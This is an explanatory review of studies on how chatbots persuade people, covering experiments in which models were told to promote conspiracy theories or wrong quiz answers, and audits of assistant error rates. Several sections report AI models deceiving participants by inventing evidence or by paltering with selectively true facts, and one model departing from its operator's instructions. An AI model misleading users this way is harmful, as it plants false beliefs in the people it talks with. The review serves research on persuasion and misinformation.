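The first two results seem odd together, because frequent users might be expected to trust AI most. Perhaps they have seen it make more mistakes. The gap also varied by theory. It was 38.7 points for the claim that the 9/11 attacks were an inside job, but 18.3 for the claim of a cover-up at Area 51, a secretive US air base.

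These people were easier to persuade in either direction. Someone who trusts AI is more likely to accept both falsehoods and corrections from it. None of the predictors the paper reports concerned mental health, so we can't tell from the analysis whether mentally unwell people were easier to persuade.

### Misleading people with accurate claims

The third experiment repeated the second, except that the system prompt no longer allowed the AI to invent evidence and required it to always use accurate and truthful arguments. When it argued for a conspiracy theory under this rule, belief rose by only 4.55 points. The rule did not make the AI any less persuasive when it argued against a theory.

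One reason for the smaller rise is that the AI didn't really try to promote the theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to. When the researchers read 60 of these conversations, they found that the AI had often started presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief *fell* by 14.4 points in these cases.

The effect seems to have been smaller mostly because accurate arguments for these theories are less persuasive, although Costello and colleagues attribute it largely to the uncooperative conversations. For the overall average to be 4.55, the other 85.2% of conversations must have raised belief by about 7.8 points (0.852 × 7.8 − 0.148 × 14.4 ≈ 4.5). So even if the AI had always followed its instructions, the effect would have dropped from 13.6 points in the first experiment to about 7.8. The uncooperative conversations account for the further drop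 of about 3 points.

But a rise of 7.8 points is still more than half the original effect, and the AI achieved it while supposedly telling the truth. Part of the explanation is paltering, or using true statements selectively to create a false impression. The *Chicago Tribune* headline about the doctor who died after a vaccination created a false impression in this way, whether or not anyone intended it.

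A chatbot could do the same with the assassination of John F. Kennedy. It could say, truthfully, that a committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in 1979 that Kennedy was probably the victim of a conspiracy. It could leave out that this conclusion relied heavily on a sound recording, and that a panel of scientists later rejected the committee's interpretation of it. A fact-checker who checked each sentence of the answer would find nothing false.

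The researchers used other AI models to extract the persuading AI's factual claims and check them against the web. Only 26.5% of its claims for the conspiracy theories scored as false, even in the first experiment, where it was free to make things up. Belief still rose by 10.7 points in the most accurate quarter of those conversations, so the AI often didn't need to make up evidence to persuade people.

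The comparison between experiments is a little uncertain because each one had different participants, and those in the third were about 11 years younger on average. Age didn't predict how much people changed their minds, so this probably isn't a serious problem. A few of the AI's claims may also have been false despite the instruction.

### What newer models did

The fourth experiment tested four more recent models with their normal safeguards, and again allowed them to invent evidence. Three of them were effective in both directions:

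| Model | Rise in belief when told to argue for the theory | Fall in belief when told to argue against it | False share of claims made for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 23.2 points | 17.1 points | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 20.9 points | 18.5 points | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 16.1 points | 25.3 points | 88.6% |

These increases are larger than GPT-4o's, but the newer models wrote about twice as much as the standard GPT-4o, so they may not have been more persuasive per word. Claude made the fewest false claims of the three and had the largest effect. This is consistent with the earlier evidence that an AI doesn't need many falsehoods to promote a conspiracy theory, but with only three models, it could easily be a coincidence.

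OpenAI's GPT-5.2 argued for the conspiracy theory in only 21.4% of the conversations where it was told to. It argued against the theory in 62.5% and refused in 15.6%. Only 3.6% of its claims were false. Participants who were supposed to hear a case for the theory ended up believing it 14 points less. In this experiment, the operator's instruction to mislead had opposite effects depending on which company's model received it.

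### From believing to posting

In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. Nobody published the posts. The researchers counted a participant as willing to spread the theory if their post supported it and they rated their likelihood of sharing above 50 out of 100.

When the AI argued against the theory, the share of people willing to spread it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22.2 points. When the AI argued for the theory, the share willing to spread it rose by only 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and about 4 with Gemini. None of these increases was statistically significant, but those with Claude and Grok came close, so there may well have been a real increase.

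Costello and colleagues calculate that when the model did as it was told, arguing against a theory had roughly three times as much effect on what people would post as arguing for it. They also give a ratio of 28 for the full sample, but that is a misleading measure of how people respond because it includes all the conversations in which GPT-5.2 was told to promote a theory and argued against it instead.

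Their explanation is that people are more careful with claims they share under their own names, because sharing something false can damage their reputation. If so, a chatbot that changes many minds in private may not add as much to the false claims circulating online. But people can act on beliefs they never post about, for example by refusing a vaccine.

### How people rated the AI that misled them

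After the conversation, participants rated how strong the AI's arguments were, how much they had learned, how unbiased it seemed and how collaborative it was. The published results conflict. According to the January version, people rated the AI more positively when it promoted the conspiracy theory, and their trust in AI increased more. The abstract and discussion of the later version also report higher ratings for the AI that promoted the theory. But that version's pooled analysis of all four experiments shows the opposite, with ratings 0.23 SD higher for the AI that argued against the theory.

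Both could be true only if the fourth experiment very strongly reversed the pattern, since more than two-thirds of the participants were in the first three. A mix-up of the two groups in the pooled analysis seems more likely. Either way, the difference in ratings was modest, and people did not clearly rate the misleading AI lower.

### Wrong answers with money at stake

Conspiracy theories are a special case because people can rarely check them and may never find out whether they were right. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used quiz questions with right answers and paid participants for answering correctly.

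In their first experiment, 888 people each answered ten two-option questions involving trivia, illusions and forecasts of events. Some worked alone, and others chatted with either a human or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to steer the person towards the right or wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money when they succeeded. Participants knew that their partner might be a human or an AI, and that its input "may or may not be helpful."

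| Persuader | Correct answers when it argued for the right option | Correct answers when it argued for the wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People who worked alone got 70.2% right. Claude's false arguments therefore turned about 15 answers in every 100 from right to wrong, almost twice as many as the human persuaders' did. Participants chose the wrong answer Claude argued for 45.7% of the time, but this figure overstates its effect, because they would have got about 30% of the questions wrong anyway.

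Accuracy fell by 15.1 points when Claude misled people and rose by 12.2 when it helped them, but from a baseline of 70.2% it had much more room to fall than to rise. Relative to that room, Claude corrected about 41% of the answers that would have been wrong and spoiled about 22% of those that would have been right. By this measure there was a clear truth advantage, unlike in the first two conspiracy experiments. The likely reason is that people already knew some of the answers and could check Claude's claims against what they knew, whereas the conspiracy experiments had selected people who were unsure.

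A second experiment with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. Participants' accuracy fell from 75.3% to 57.8% when the AI argued for the wrong answer. On the question types that both experiments shared, DeepSeek was also better than the human persuaders at misleading people, but no better at helping them answer correctly.

Claude and DeepSeek wrote much longer messages than the humans did, and Claude used more words of total certainty, such as "absolutely" and "definitely". These words were linked to greater success in persuading people, but the analysis was exploratory, and other features of the AI's writing could be responsible.

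People became harder to mislead as the quiz went on. Claude's success rate when arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, or about 14 points by the tenth. Its success rate with right answers didn't clearly change. Liu and colleagues suggest that people learned to discount the AI once they had caught it arguing for something false. Participants followed Claude 60.5% of the time after they had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while it argued for the wrong one, compared with 72.6% of the time otherwise.

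Some of this difference might be because people who know more trivia resist more often throughout. But the same comparison showed almost no difference with human persuaders (59.1% and 60.0%), so knowledge is unlikely to be the whole explanation. This kind of learning depends on catching the AI in an error. People get many chances to do that in a quiz where it argues for the wrong answer half the time, but they may get none in a single conversation about the Kennedy assassination.

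The quiz results seem to conflict with the meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues, which found AI and humans equally persuasive. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, points out that most of the variation between the studies in that meta-analysis came from the model, the topic and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message. Newer models have been more persuasive than humans in live conversation, and the quiz results fit that pattern.

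### Were participants only playing along?

The main evidence in the conspiracy experiments is a number that participants chose on a slider. A participant who notices that the AI is arguing for a theory might move the slider up to be cooperative, without believing the theory any more than before. Psychologists call this a demand effect.

Costello and colleagues reply that earlier research found little sign of demand effects in online experiments. They add that participants who were only trying to please would have changed their posts as readily as their ratings, and they didn't. This second argument is reasonable but not decisive, because participants might well raise their ratings to please the researchers but be unwilling to write posts that make themselves look foolish.

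The third experiment provides better evidence. The effect shrank considerably when the AI had to use accurate claims, although participants couldn't see the system prompt and the AI still openly argued for the theory in most conversations. If participants had only been cooperating, their answers should have shifted about as much as before, so the content of the arguments must have mattered.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) provides similar evidence. Its participants believed conspiracy theories about the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump or the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. A conversation in which an AI argued against the theory reduced belief by about 7 points compared with a conversation about an irrelevant topic. A fixed list of information reduced it by only about 1 point. Participants who wanted to please the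 researchers could have reported less belief just as easily after reading the list.

The quiz avoids most of the problem because participants lost money when they followed the AI to a wrong answer, and few people would pay to be polite to a chatbot. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) also involved real money, and found that an AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to Save the Children. Donating doesn't require believing anything false, but the result shows that AI persuasion can change behavior, not just survey answers.

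Playing along may account for a few of the 13.6 points. It is hard to see how it could account for most of them.

### Correction, and how long the beliefs might last

Everyone whose AI had promoted a conspiracy theory received a correction before leaving the study. They first read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood this. They then talked with a second AI, which had the full transcript and was told to rebut each false claim. Afterwards, they believed the theory less than they had at the start of the study.

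This result is encouraging, but demand effects probably influenced it more than any other. The researchers had just told participants that the AI had probably misled them, so participants could easily tell which way they were expected to move the slider. The fourth experiment is somewhat reassuring, because people whose AI had argued *against* the theory also had a corrective conversation, and their belief stayed lower. The second AI therefore didn't simply push people back towards where they had started.

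Outside an experiment, few people would get this kind of correction. Someone would have to know that a chatbot had misled them, have a record of the whole conversation, and go through it point by point straight away. A general fact-check published a week later would probably be less effective, especially against true but misleading statements.

As with the reading experiments, nobody knows how long the new beliefs would have lasted, because the researchers corrected everyone within minutes. Liu and colleagues didn't follow up their quiz takers either. The only long-term evidence comes from the 2024 experiment, where the effect of the AI's arguments against conspiracy theories lasted two months. The effect of arguments for a falsehood might last as long, since people rarely go back to check a claim they have accepted. It might also fade faster, because someone who has just adopted a false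 belief is more likely to come across evidence against their new view than someone who has just given one up.

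## Why are AI arguments persuasive even when they are false?

The leading explanation is that chatbots persuade people by supplying a lot of relevant, specific information. Someone talking with an AI may read dozens of factual claims in a few minutes and can't check more than a few before the next reply arrives. If this is right, false claims persuade for the same reason as true ones. Both look like evidence, and they are hard to tell apart during the conversation.

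### What makes a chatbot more persuasive?

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (*Science*, December 2025), tested this account in three experiments covering 707 political issues. The experiments involved 42,357 UK adults, but the paper counts 76,977 participants because some people took part more than once. Participants rated their agreement with statements about an issue from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 LLMs that argued for one side, and rated the statements again. After conversations that lasted nine minutes on average, their ratings were typically 9.4 points closer to the AI's side than those of a control group that had no such conversation.

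Most of these issues were questions of policy, not fact, but the researchers also checked whether the models' factual claims were true. They used one AI to extract 466,769 of these claims from the conversations and another, with web search, to rate each claim's accuracy. On a sample of messages, these ratings agreed well with professional fact-checkers' ratings (a correlation of 0.84).

The researchers varied several things that might make a model more persuasive, including post-training, the further training that shapes its behavior after it has learned from text.

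| Change | Extra shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | 1.6 points |
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o (March 2025 instead of August 2024) | 3.5 points |
| Sending the draft reply most likely to persuade, open-source models | 2.3 points |
| Sending the draft reply most likely to persuade, commercial models | 0.6 points |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
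| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 points |

For a 2025 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot then wrote at least 12 drafts of each reply and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The researchers report that this raised the persuasive effect of a small Llama model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. This increase of about half is probably the source of the paper's headline figure of 51% for post-training.

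The headline 27% figure for prompting compares the instruction to use facts and evidence (10.6 points) with a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible (8.3 points).

Personalisation had a surprisingly small effect, given how much people have worried about AI tailoring propaganda to each voter. The models received people's initial opinions and reasons, and in some experiments also their age, gender and politics, but no way of using this information added more than 1 point. Model size mattered more, although Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable advantage for larger models among the commercial ones.

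### The number of claims

The researchers gave the models eight persuasion strategies, and the instruction to use facts and evidence worked best. Two strategies that human campaigners use did worse than the basic instruction: appealing to the listener's moral values, and "deep canvassing", in which the persuader draws out the listener's views before arguing.

The most persuasive strategies also produced the most checkable factual claims per conversation, a measure the researchers call information density. The March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Information density accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasiveness across all conditions, and 75% among commercial models.

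This doesn't prove that the claims themselves persuaded people. The researchers randomly assigned the instructions, but an instruction to use facts may also change a model's tone or how well it organises an argument.

Hackenburg and a partly different team tested this more directly in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their human persuaders included elite debaters, who took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply. The AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its persuasive effect fell from about 14 points to about 10. With those limits, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against the AI.

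So the volume of information seems to explain the AI's *advantage* over people. It explains less of the AI's total effect, since its persuasiveness fell by less than a third when it made two-thirds fewer claims.

In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the AI researcher Jillian Fisher calls it an open question why reciting facts makes chatbots, but not humans, more persuasive. But the debater experiments suggest that facts also make humans more persuasive. People who made more claims were more persuasive, and those who relied on stories or careful listening did no better than those who relied on information. The difference may just be that humans are too slow to use many facts.

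It isn't clear why more claims are more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one a particular person finds convincing. People might also treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, which would make padding nearly as persuasive as evidence.

There is better evidence that listeners can't tell which claims are false. The AI made 37 claims in a typical 14-minute conversation, or about one every 23 seconds. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". People's feeling that they had learned a lot was linked as strongly to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones. This fits the vigilance account, since few people know enough about, say, housing statistics to notice a wrong number.

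Much of the AI's effect on people's opinions faded with time. In the *Science* experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the debater experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. But the human persuaders' effect faded at least as much in proportion, from 7.3 points to 0.4, so opinions that people formed after the AI's rapid stream of claims were no more fragile than those they formed after talking to a human.

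### Do false claims persuade better than true ones?

Across all the *Science* experiments, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the March 2025 GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. GPT-4.5's share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The newer post-training that made GPT-4o more persuasive also lowered its accuracy by 12.5 percentage points.

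One interpretation is that false claims are more persuasive, perhaps because a model can invent exactly the evidence it needs. Another is that they are a by-product of making more claims of every kind. The most persuasive combinations of model, instruction and training show why these are hard to separate:

| | Average conversation | Most persuasive combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
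| Factual claims | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share inaccurate | 16% | 30% |
| Inaccurate claims (approximate) | 1 | 7 |
| Accurate claims (approximate) | 5 | 16 |

People in the most persuasive conversations read about seven times as many false claims and about three times as many true ones, and either kind of claim could have changed their minds.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in two ways and favour the by-product interpretation. In the first test, they told a large Llama model to use fabricated information. A larger share of its claims were inaccurate, but the model was no more persuasive.

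That test is much weaker than it seems, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, or half a claim in a conversation with 20 claims. Even if a false claim were three times as persuasive as a true one, the extra half claim would add only about 0.3 points (0.5 × 0.6), which the experiment was far too imprecise to detect.

In the second, more informative test, the researchers checked whether, across all the conditions, models that made more false claims were more persuasive than others that made the same total number of claims. They found no sign of this in any of the three experiments. In the debater experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. These are correlations, but they come from many conversations and agree with each other.

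Models can become more persuasive without becoming less accurate. When the researchers gave models of different sizes the same post-training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. So the loss of accuracy probably comes from how people get models to produce more claims. A model that has to find 25 supporting facts will start with those it is most likely to get right and then turn to less reliable ones. Commenting on another set of experiments, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai write that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in what models "know", and so spread inaccuracies even when models are instructed to be truthful (quoted in Nature Asia, 2025).

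The by-product interpretation works for policy questions because there are usually plenty of true facts on both sides. It works less well for conspiracy theories, since telling GPT-4o to be truthful weakened its arguments for them but not its arguments against them. It seems that false claims aren't inherently more persuasive than true ones, but are useful when there aren't enough true ones.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

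In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues started with a conversation that they knew would weaken belief in conspiracy theories, then changed one feature at a time to see which changes stopped it from working. The two experiments included 2,193 US adults in total.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| **First experiment (GPT-4)** | |
| Full conversation | 10.9 points |
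| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 points |
| AI's replies about half as long | 13.8 points |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 points |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 points |
| **Second experiment (GPT-5.2)** | |
| Full conversation | 14.6 points |
| One tailored message instead of a conversation | 11.8 points |
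| Conversation about an unrelated topic | 1.4 points |

Only removing the evidence and reasoning made a large difference. In that version, the AI still said the theory was false and was as friendly as before. It used more stories and analogies, and often asked people to think about the victims of events such as 9/11. But it made an average of only 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

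Without evidence, belief fell by 3.8 points, about a third of the full effect. This is a rough limit on how much everything other than the evidence can reduce belief on its own. If ratings would have fallen by 1.4 points anyway, as they did in the second experiment's control group, the share is about a quarter (2.4 out of 9.5 points). The other features could contribute more alongside evidence, since friendliness or trust might make people more willing to consider it.

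The other changes may also have had effects that the experiments missed. The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, which is more than half the full effect. It shows that a neutral appearance, long replies and a friendly format aren't essential, but any of them might still help a little. The single message produced an estimated 79% of the full effect, so the conversation may have contributed the rest.

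The result for shorter replies is hard to reconcile with information density. Shortening the replies reduced the number of claims from 26.2 to 17.7. At 0.3 points per claim, this should have reduced the AI's effect by about 2.6 points, but belief fell slightly further with the shorter replies. If each extra claim adds less than the one before, as the debater experiments suggest, the expected loss is only about 1.5 points, which is just within the experiment's margin of error.

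Costello and colleagues suggest that persuasion may depend on having the right counterevidence. Someone who thinks the Apollo flag was waving in the wind needs to hear about the rod along its top edge, and ten other facts about the Moon may add little. This would explain why a conversation changed people's beliefs about the Trump and Kirk shootings, while a fixed list of information barely did.

### From correcting beliefs to creating them

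In all the ingredient experiments, the AI argued against beliefs that were probably false. Costello and colleagues did not repeat the experiments with an AI arguing for a falsehood, so their results don't directly show why people accept false claims.

Evidence probably also helps an AI persuade people of a conspiracy theory, since it helps when an AI argues against one or for a politician. When Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots that argued for election candidates, preventing the chatbots from using facts and evidence cut their persuasive power by more than half, according to PsyPost.

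True and false arguments differ mainly in the supply of evidence. An AI arguing that the Moon landings were real can draw on thousands of true and relevant facts, while one arguing that they were faked has to select misleading facts or make some up. This may be only a small handicap during a conversation, since people are bad at spotting false claims. It could matter more afterwards, because a person who looks up the AI's best evidence will find that the evidence for real landings holds up and the evidence for faked ones often doesn't.

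The results for length and format are less certain to apply to an AI promoting a falsehood, which may need more claims to make up for weaker ones and may depend more on conversation to answer objections. The participants also differed, since the correction experiments recruited believers and the others recruited people who were unsure.

### Do people trust machines to be neutral?

People might defer to a chatbot because they think a machine has no agenda, and there is some evidence for this. Costello and colleagues combined three experiments with 2,594 people and found that the AI's arguments against conspiracy theories worked better on people who trusted AI more. Each extra point on a seven-point trust scale was associated with about 2 more points of belief change. People whose trust was one standard deviation below average still changed their beliefs by 10.7 points.

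*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was less persuasive about economic misconceptions when people saw it as politically biased.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 UK adults talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points when people saw no label and by 13.1 points when a label identified it as an AI. The shift was only 6.3 points in another group that also saw the chatbot's actual instructions, including which side to argue for and an order to hide its aim.

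This result is compatible with *Just the Facts*, even though announcing the AI's aim made little difference there. The margin of error in *Just the Facts* includes a loss of up to 6.1 points out of 10.9, more than half. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also told people about a campaign and an attempt at concealment, which gives them more reason for suspicion than learning that an AI will try to change their minds.

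AI can persuade people even if they don't trust it more than humans. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people gave comments labelled as human an average trust rating of 3.69, compared with 2.93 for comments labelled as AI. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) tested the effects of the label and the text separately. People trusted health information more when an AI had written it than when a human had (3.85 against 3.62), but less when it was labelled as AI than when it was labelled as human (3.67 against 3.80). They seem to like what AI writes even though they trust AI less as a source.

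### Warmth, confidence and flattery

A chatbot is patient and polite, which might make people less defensive. The best evidence for this is that conversations persuade more than fixed text. In the *Science* experiments, a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and talking with the same model moved them about 3 points more. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interaction, but its experiments were smaller.

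But conversations also contain more information than short messages, so warmth may not be the reason. In *Just the Facts*, the AI was much less warm when it was told to inform people instead of persuading them, but it was just as effective. When it had no evidence, it was as warm as usual but much less effective. These results are fairly strong evidence that warmth isn't the main cause, at least when an AI is arguing against something a person believes.

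The evidence that confidence makes AI more persuasive is mixed. In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, Claude's use of words expressing total certainty was linked to its success. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) cites research in which people trusted news chatbots more when they confidently presented claims backed by evidence, but this doesn't separate the effect of confidence from that of evidence. In the debater experiments, the AI used fewer words of certainty and emphasis than the humans, although it also hedged less. Adjusting for these differences did not reduce its advantage.

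Neither Liu and colleagues nor the debater experiments randomly varied how confident the AI sounded, so confidence could have a moderate effect on persuasion. It could also matter more in a short answer to a factual question, where the person has little evidence to weigh.

Flattery is the least supported explanation of these results, partly because the experiments gave it little chance to work. Costello and colleagues found no link between belief change and how much the AI validated people and looked for common ground with them, and some unpersuaded participants complained that the AI was obsequious. But in most of these conversations, the researchers had told the AI which side to argue for regardless of what the person thought, so it could compliment people on their curiosity but usually couldn't tell them they were right.

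## Do people notice when an ordinary assistant is wrong?

The chatbots in the conspiracy and quiz experiments argued for falsehoods because researchers told them to. Most people get false answers when they ask an assistant for help and it makes a mistake. Which?, a British consumer organisation, found several mistakes when it tested assistants on everyday questions. Microsoft's Copilot wrongly said that passengers are always entitled to a full refund if their flight is cancelled or delayed. ChatGPT said that travel insurance was mandatory for visits to Europe's Schengen area, but this is true only for people who travel on a visa.

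A user who believes either answer has acquired a false belief, even though nobody was trying to persuade them. How common this is depends on how often assistants make mistakes and how often users catch them.

### How often assistants are wrong

Failure rates in recent audits range from 12% to 90%, mostly because the audits count different things. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots with 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC news over two weeks in February 2026. In the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) study *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged more than 3,000 answers about the news. The evaluator Forum AI asked four chatbots about elections and other news, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of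 Midterms* (2026).

NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on 10 false claims that were spreading online. *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) describes a test of five chatbots on health.

| Audit | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Suzgun and colleagues | Choosing the wrong option out of five | 12% |
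| EBU | A major accuracy problem | 20% |
| EBU | Any significant problem, including poor sourcing | 45% |
| Forum AI, election questions | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Forum AI, election questions | A failure of accuracy, bias or source selection | 90% |
| NewsGuard | Repeating a false claim | More than 28% |
| Houston | A "highly problematic" medical answer | About 20% |

The 12% error rate is probably too low an estimate for everyday use, because users don't give a chatbot five answers to choose from. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the options from one day's questions, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 17 percentage points, which would raise the error rate to about 28%. But their questions asked for exact details, such as how many detainees had been moved from Syria to Iraq. A wrong figure may not mislead someone much if they only want the gist of a story.

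The EBU's 20% is closer to what a reader would call a wrong answer. It includes invented details and outdated information, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. The assistants in that audit are now more than a year old, although the EBU was still citing the results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). NewsGuard's rate is a poor guide to ordinary questions, because all of its test claims are false. The rate also varies a lot, and was 35% in NewsGuard (2025), up from 18% a year earlier.

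The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* names them as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Full Fact marked the answers for factual accuracy, consistency, sourcing and timeliness. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that the chatbots answered many of the questions reliably and that none repeated the main misinformation about the more sensitive topics.

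The common mistakes were subtler. Some chatbots presented old information as current, and several gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. Errors like these must be very hard to notice, because the answer used to be right or is right elsewhere in the UK.

Chatbots do much worse when the question contains a mistake, so people who already have a fact wrong are more likely to get a wrong answer. Suzgun and colleagues changed one detail in some of their questions, as if the user had misremembered a story. The four chatbots in this test had answered 88% to 96% of normal questions correctly. With the false detail, Grok 4 got 70% right and GPT-5 got 19%, and the most vulnerable model accepted the false detail 64% of the time.

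Search engines make mistakes too, and may be worse for some questions. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports a test using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

### An adviser that is always wrong

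None of these audits measured whether users notice the errors. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied this by controlling how often an AI adviser was right. In each of its four experiments, participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. For example, they had to choose which would be smoother, a billiard ball or the Earth shrunk to the same size. Participants then discussed five of the questions with the adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again.

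In the first four conversations, the adviser built a track record by arguing for the right answer every time, half of the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth conversation, it always argued against the participant's own answer, and the main result is how many people switched to the adviser's answer. In some groups, the researchers also showed participants the right answer after each conversation.

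The advisers were GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. They had instructions to argue for an assigned answer and could use false information to do it. The experiments therefore measure whether people detect an ordinary assistant's mistakes, not how often it makes them. Participants knew that the adviser "may not always be correct", but not that it had been told what to argue.

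| Experiment | Feedback? | Adviser had always been right | Right half of the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: a question people were unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: a question people were unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: a question people were confidently right about | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3: a question people were confidently right about | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
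| 4: a question people were confident about, GPT-5 adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |
| 4: a question people were confident about, human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | Not tested |

Each percentage is the share of people who followed the adviser in the fifth conversation. The figures for the first two experiments are high partly because people were so unsure of their answers. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of participants in the first experiment would have switched by chance.

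The third experiment is the best test, because it randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, and chance switching was only about 3%. In the fifth conversation, every adviser argued for a wrong answer. People who received feedback had clearly learned which adviser to trust, and 67% followed the reliable one, while 21% followed the unreliable one. That 67% gave up a correct answer, which they had been about 95% sure of, after an adviser with a perfect record argued against it. An assistant that is nearly always right might mislead people very effectively when it is wrong.

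Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not make people noticeably more careful. They followed the always-wrong adviser 48% of the time and the reliable one 38% of the time. The two groups had only 97 people between them, so the 10-point difference could easily be due to chance and doesn't show that people preferred the worse adviser.

### Noticing an error without distrusting the adviser

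Participants sensed some of the errors. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, people without feedback who initially disagreed with the adviser switched to its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% of the time when it was wrong. In the second experiment, participants correctly judged afterwards that the always-right adviser had made fewer mistakes than the others. But sensing errors in these ways did not make people less likely to follow a bad adviser in the fifth conversation. They seem to have rejected particular answers without concluding that the adviser was unreliable.

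This is compatible with the quiz by Liu and colleagues, where people became harder to mislead as they went along. Claude's success at persuading people of wrong answers in that quiz fell by only about 1.6 points per question. Over four questions that would be about 6 points, and the experiments by Jones and colleagues were much too small to detect a drop of that size. Participants in those experiments also had less reason to keep track because, unlike those in the quiz, they weren't paid for right answers. People probably learn a little from errors they catch themselves, but much more slowly than from being told the right answer.

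Even with feedback, people were unsure why the adviser was wrong. In the first experiment, they thought the always-wrong adviser was about as likely to be making honest errors as following instructions to mislead them. After the fifth conversation, they rated it as unreliable (2.5 out of 7), but 61% of them had just followed its advice.

### Human advisers and the truth advantage

In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 advised some people and other participants advised the rest. Over the five conversations, people ended up with GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. The difference was already there in the first conversation, before either adviser had a track record. Of those who talked with GPT-5, 94% identified it as an AI, so the difference wasn't because people mistook it for a person.

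These human advisers were not experts, however. They argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned, often without knowing much about the subject, and their messages were about a quarter as long as GPT-5's. They made false statements in 35% of the conversations where they defended a *true* answer, compared with 5% for GPT-5. One told their partner that helium makes a balloon defy gravity. A good track record helped GPT-5 a lot and the human advisers hardly at all, perhaps because the human advisers' explanations gave people little reason to expect them to be right again.

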